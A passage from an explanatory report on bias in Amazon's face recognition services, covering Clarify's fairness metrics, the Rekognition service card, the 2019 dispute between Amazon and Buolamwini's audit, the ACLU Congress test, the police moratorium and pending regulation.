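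After training, Clarify compares the model's predictions with the correct labels. It offers eleven measures for this, most of them calculated from each group's confusion matrix. AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* cautions that the ideas of fairness behind them "cannot all be satisfied simultaneously". People still have to decide which ones matter. AWS's *Fairness, model explainability and bias detection with SageMaker Clarify* adds that Clarify can monitor a model in use and detect changes in bias over time.

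AWS closed Clarify to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can still use it, but AWS does not plan any new features. AWS's *Clarify availability change* describes the bias measures as standard arithmetic that customers can reproduce with free software libraries, and offers example monitoring systems as a replacement. New customers can therefore still use the method Sephus promoted, but they have to assemble more of it themselves.

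### AI Service Cards

AI Service Cards are for customers who buy a finished service and cannot inspect its training data. Each public card covers one service's intended uses and limits and gives advice on using it. AWS (2022) published the first three on 30 November 2022, including one for face matching in Rekognition.

The version of that card for the release current on 30 October 2024 contains results from iBeta, an outside testing laboratory accredited by NIST. iBeta divided its test data into six groups by skin tone and gender and set the similarity threshold at 95. AWS reports the lowest result for any group on each of two measures:

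| Measure | Lowest result for any group | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| True match rate | 99.97185% | About 28 false non-matches per 100,000 same-person comparisons |
| True non-match rate | 99.99988% | About 1.2 false matches per million different-person comparisons |

Since no group's true match rate can exceed 100%, the rates of any two groups differ by less than 0.03 percentage points. Within that range, one group could still have ten times as many errors as another.

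The tests also used high-quality, well-lit images with no blur and nothing covering the face, so the results do not cover situations like Sephus's backlit video call. AWS warns that a dim, blurry doorway camera will probably produce different error rates from a good smartphone selfie, and tells customers to test the service on their own images.

The card omits several things that her own procedure calls for:

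- the results for the other groups, and which group did worst
- the number of people and images in each group
- error bars
- subgroup results at the threshold of 80 that AWS suggests for media
- subgroup results for age, hairstyle or poor lighting

It also does not explain how iBeta chose its pairs of different people. Two women of the same age and background are usually harder to tell apart than a young woman and an old man, so a test with many easy pairs will produce a lower false match rate.

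*FRTE Demographics* gives more detail about this from NIST's own tests of face recognition algorithms. It compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, with the threshold set to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003. It lists the best and worst false match rates among groups defined by two sexes, five age groups and five regions. Readers can calculate how many times higher the worst rate is than the best, which is impossible with Amazon's figures.

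The Rekognition card covers face matching only. It has no results for gender classification, the task that the outside auditors tested.

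## Where outside critics agree and disagree with her

Sephus and the outside critics largely agree on how face systems go wrong. They disagree on how much of the problem improving accuracy would solve and on who should do the testing. Amazon and its auditors also argued publicly in 2019 over what counts as a fair test, but Sephus took no visible part in that dispute.

### Common ground

Sephus agrees with the audits' main finding that gender classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, and like Buolamwini and Gebru she recommends testing intersectional subgroups. In *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), Buolamwini told a committee of the US House of Representatives that a single accuracy figure is not enough. Her example supports Sephus's remark about digging deeper. When she and Gebru divided women by individual skin type, instead of just lighter and darker, the error rate reached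 47% in the worst case, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Buolamwini also shares Sephus's concerns about labels and where data comes from. She added that annotators are often poorly paid and may not know what their work is for. She supported documenting datasets with methods such as Datasheets for Datasets, which Gebru developed with colleagues. It covers many of the same topics as the dataset questions in Sephus's slides. Buolamwini also warned that classifying gender with two labels may erase transgender and non-binary people. The same concern is behind Sephus's question about whether developers should build such classifiers at all.

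Sephus wants regulation too, but has been vague about what it should include. When the CodeNewbie host suggested in 2019 that companies have little financial reason to regulate themselves, she replied that companies, engineers, government and regulators all had to work on "realistic solutions that are enforceable". Two years later she told Herseim that policy had not kept up with technology, and that stakeholders should agree on the conditions before anyone relies on such tools in daily life, which, taken literally, would mean a far-reaching pause. She did not propose a particular law or ban in either interview, whereas several of the critics want governments to stop using face recognition altogether.

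### Accuracy and abuse

Buolamwini wrote in *Amazon should halt use of facial recognition technology for policing* (January 2019) that Amazon's services "can be abused regardless of accuracy". A more accurate system would make it easier for a police force to identify everyone at a protest. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, writes that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also considers the technology too dangerous even if it is fully accurate.

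In Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020), Raji gave the example of a Brooklyn landlord who wanted to install face recognition in a rent-controlled building where most of the tenants were Black. When Raji spoke to the tenants, she found that their main fear was that the landlord, who had a financial incentive to evict them, would use the system to monitor and control them. Equal error rates would not have addressed that fear. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, speaking on the same programme, said that more accurate tools could lead to "a more honed injustice".

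But accuracy matters a great deal to people who need a system to recognise them. Buolamwini's own testimony cites William Fambrough, a driver who sued Uber in May 2019 after it deactivated his account. He alleged that the app did not recognise his selfies and worked better for white drivers. If he was right, a lower false non-match rate for darker-skinned people would have protected his income.

Sephus told Herseim that developers have to "consider the end-use" and adapt to its risks, so a phone lock and a police search need not meet the same standard. This approach leaves room for rejecting some uses, but in the CodeNewbie and Herseim interviews she did not name any use of face recognition that she would rule out. When the CodeNewbie host brought up police cameras in Detroit, Sephus talked about a backlit video call, diverse teams and thorough testing, but not about whether the police should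 have the technology.

Improving accuracy can also conflict with getting consent. Buolamwini told Congress that the usual response to an unbalanced dataset is to collect more faces, often from the internet and without consent. Sephus asks in her slides whether the people in a dataset consented, but a team that insists on consent may struggle to get the extra images her method requires.

### Influence from inside

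Sephus told Herseim that she feels encouraged to go to work because Amazon has so much impact and "I can be an influence from the inside". Employees can examine the training data, test a new version before customers get it, and change the model. Outside auditors usually see only the results, so they can find a gap, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, but can't establish its cause.

Buolamwini objects that employees do not control a company's priorities. After Gender Shades, people at technology companies told her that in some cases junior staff had noticed signs of bias but senior managers had not acted. One head of quality assurance regretted not testing on darker-skinned faces, which would have taken more work than the company thought necessary to sell the product. Other teams had never considered skin type.

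A third group of companies had executives of colour. Some of these executives knew about the bias from personal experience and were working against it, but their products were still biased, partly because the available models and data were. This group is the most relevant to Sephus, who told Herseim that she is usually the only Black woman from the South with an engineering PhD in the room. Buolamwini called diversity necessary but only "a starting point", and asked for outside oversight, regulation and ways for people to get redress.

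The history of the audits supports both women's views. The three companies named in Gender Shades had all released more accurate versions of their systems by August 2018, and Sephus's assignment followed the outside findings about Amazon. People inside the companies had to make the fixes, and public pressure probably gave them a reason and the resources to do it, though nobody can know what the companies would have done without that pressure.

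Company testing and outside audits are not interchangeable, because a company also chooses which of its results to publish. Amazon's AI Service Card for face matching, for example, gives only the lowest result for any group. Outside auditors can publish embarrassing results, but they need funding independent of the companies they test. Buolamwini was troubled that Amazon was co-funding fairness research with the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency, shortly after attacking her work. The NSF chose the projects without Amazon's input, but she said the arrangement still made her less likely to apply.

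### Amazon's reply to the 2019 audit

The attack Buolamwini meant began in January 2019, a day after she and Raji published their audit. AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* called their work misleading. Matt Wood, then AWS's general manager of artificial intelligence, signed the reply. Buolamwini answered him in a long post, summarised in Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

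| Issue | Amazon's argument | Buolamwini's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The audit tested face analysis, which uses different technology and training data from face recognition. | All systems that analyse faces need testing for harmful bias, and the two technologies are related. |
| Threshold | The auditors did not state their confidence threshold, and results are very different at the recommended one. | A system can be confident and wrong, and users often keep the default settings. |
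| Version | Amazon had made significant improvements in November 2018, after the test. | Some customers still use older versions. |
| Amazon's own tests | They found no significant difference between ethnic groups in gender classification. | Amazon gave too little information about its test data for anyone to check for bias. |

Wood's arguments should not be read as Sephus's, since she did not sign Amazon's reply and did not discuss the dispute when she spoke to CodeNewbie or Herseim. The closest she came was telling CodeNewbie that some news articles left out a lot about the technology.

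Amazon was right in one respect, because a 31% error rate in labelling darker-skinned women's gender does not mean that Rekognition would confuse 31% of them with someone else. Many news reports blurred this distinction between classifying gender and identifying people. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, complained in *Note to Press* (2019) that the two tasks are "as different as apple trees and apple sauce".

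The threshold argument is weaker. Wood recommended a 99% threshold for police using face recognition, but the audit tested gender labeling. Excluding uncertain gender labels would probably have lowered the audit's error rate, as it did in IBM's test, but only by leaving some faces unlabeled.

Amazon's own tests are hard to assess. For gender classification, the company used more than 12,000 images, with 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups. This set is far larger than the parliamentary benchmark, but Wood published no error rates. Amazon also grouped people by ethnicity rather than skin tone, so the South Asian group, for example, could include people with very different skin types.

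For face recognition, Amazon compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a collection of a million images and found no false matches at a threshold of 99%. Wood did not say how many parliamentary photographs Amazon used. If n independent searches produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n at 95% confidence, or three per 1,000 for a test of 1,000 searches. Wood also did not give the false non-match rate, which such a high threshold tends to raise.

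Amazon added that it could not reproduce the audit and that the researchers had not accepted its offers to collaborate. Buolamwini told Congress that her method had been public since 2017 and that anyone could get the photographs for non-commercial use. Researchers at IBM and Microsoft who could not agree to those terms had built comparable datasets from the published instructions.

### The researchers' letter

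In early April 2019, a group of AI researchers published an open letter defending the audit and asking Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to the police. *AI experts question Amazon's facial-recognition technology*, by Metz and Singer, reported at least 25 signatories at first, and there were more than 70 by the time Buolamwini testified in June. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

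The signatories rejected Amazon's sharp division between the two tasks. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) quotes their central claim, that "bias found in one system is cause for concern in the other", above all in policing. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reports that they also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than it deserves. A common defence of police use is that an officer makes the final decision, but this protects people less if the officer tends to believe the computer.

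One signatory, Anima Anandkumar, was a principal scientist at AWS from 2016 to 2018 and signed after leaving. In Jacoby's interview *Anima Anandkumar*, for the television series Frontline, she argued that gender classification is easier than face recognition, because a system has to get a person's gender right before it can get their identity right. Poor results on gender classification would therefore be a warning about face recognition. She had hoped for a reply that involved Amazon's scientists and reported performance figures.

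Her argument is plausible but not conclusive. A recognition system can compare two faces without assigning a gender, and the FHIBE results show that a gap can change direction between tasks. But when NIST tested recognition algorithms from many developers later in 2019, it found that false match rates for African American and Asian faces were often 10 to 100 times higher than for white faces. The letter's cautious wording was therefore justified. An audit of gender classification could not measure bias in Rekognition's face matching, but it was a good reason to test the matching separately for each group. Sephus's own procedure would require such a test, but Wood did not report results by group.

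### The ACLU's test on members of Congress

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, had already tested Rekognition's face matching by comparing photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. Snow (2018), in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reports that the test cost $12.33 and used Amazon's default settings.

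The test made about 13.4 million comparisons between the 535 members of Congress and arrest photographs, and wrongly matched 28 members. If each of the 28 had one false match, the false match rate was about two per million comparisons, yet about one member in 19 was wrongly matched. Nearly 40% of the 28 were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. The test therefore wrongly matched about 10% of the members of colour and 4% of the white members. A result this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

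This does not prove that the software was less accurate on people of colour. Snow does not give the racial make-up of the arrest photographs. If they included a high proportion of Black people, Black members of Congress would have had more potential lookalikes. But police databases can have the same imbalance, so people searched against them would face similar consequences.

Amazon objected to the threshold, saying in a post excerpted by Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018) that the 80% default suited many purposes but not public safety, for which it recommended 99%. A higher threshold would have removed some of the false matches, but Amazon's advice had not been consistent. *About Face*, by the government watchdog group POGO, notes that Amazon had earlier used 85% in an example about finding persons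 of interest, and that it first answered the ACLU by recommending 95%.

Police did not necessarily follow Amazon's advice to use a 99% confidence threshold. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of Rekognition's few publicly known police customers, used it to search roughly 350,000 mugshots. "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold," a spokesperson told Gizmodo in early 2019, according to Biometric Update. The office later said it used the matches only as leads. A test at 99% would therefore not have measured the product as this customer used it.

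### The police moratorium

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon stopped police from using its face recognition for a year. Raji welcomed this on Science Friday and said it would protect thousands of people. Benjamin warned against complacency, because schools, landlords and companies can use the same tools and then call the police.

In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). Computer Weekly reported in 2024 that the moratorium covered only face comparison by police in criminal investigations, and that police could still use Rekognition to look for missing people. Amazon was then defending a project with the FBI, saying it did not break the moratorium. A former employee, Charles Forrest, has claimed in a British lawsuit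 that Amazon sold the service to UK police despite the moratorium. Amazon denies this, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*.

Amazon gave no end date for the moratorium in 2021, and whether it still applies in December 2026 is unconfirmed. Sephus did not comment on the moratorium to Herseim, although her call to "take a step back" comes directly after the article's mention of it.

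The moratorium also does not cover armed forces. In November 2026 The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents, that an Israeli military department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition. Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition* notes that the documents do not show what threshold the department used, whether people reviewed the results, or whether any match led to an arrest. Truzman (2026) objects in *What the Guardian Didn't Explain About Amazon's Facial Recognition Tool* that the newspaper did not explain what the tool can and cannot do.

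AWS responded that it could not see how customers use its services. This is a problem for any approach that relies on guidance about proper use, including Sephus's. In 2019 Wood wrote that Amazon suspends customers who use its services irresponsibly, and that it had received no reports of police misuse. But if Amazon cannot see how customers use its services, it has to rely on others to report misuse.

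### Wrongful arrests and regulation

False matches have contributed to arrests. Herseim mentions a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after software wrongly matched him to surveillance footage. Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*, reports that the ACLU filed two more lawsuits over wrongful arrests in 2026, one in Maryland in April and one in Florida in June. These cases show how serious a false match can be, but they are evidence about Rekognition only if the police were using it. They also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many searches the police ran or how many mistakes went undiscovered.

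US federal rules remain incomplete. GAO, Congress's auditing agency, reported in March 2026 that the Justice Department had paused its final policy on face recognition. An interim policy from 2023 requires Justice Department agencies to track their use of the technology, but the department's firearms bureau had not yet written its own policy.

On 25 September 2026, members of Congress reintroduced a bill to stop federal agencies from acquiring these systems and to withhold some grants from states that do not pass similar bans. Kimery (2026) explains in *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium* that the bill would require explicit permission from Congress for federal use of biometric systems. In the ACLU's test, Rekognition had falsely matched one of the bill's sponsors, Senator Edward Markey, to an arrest photograph.
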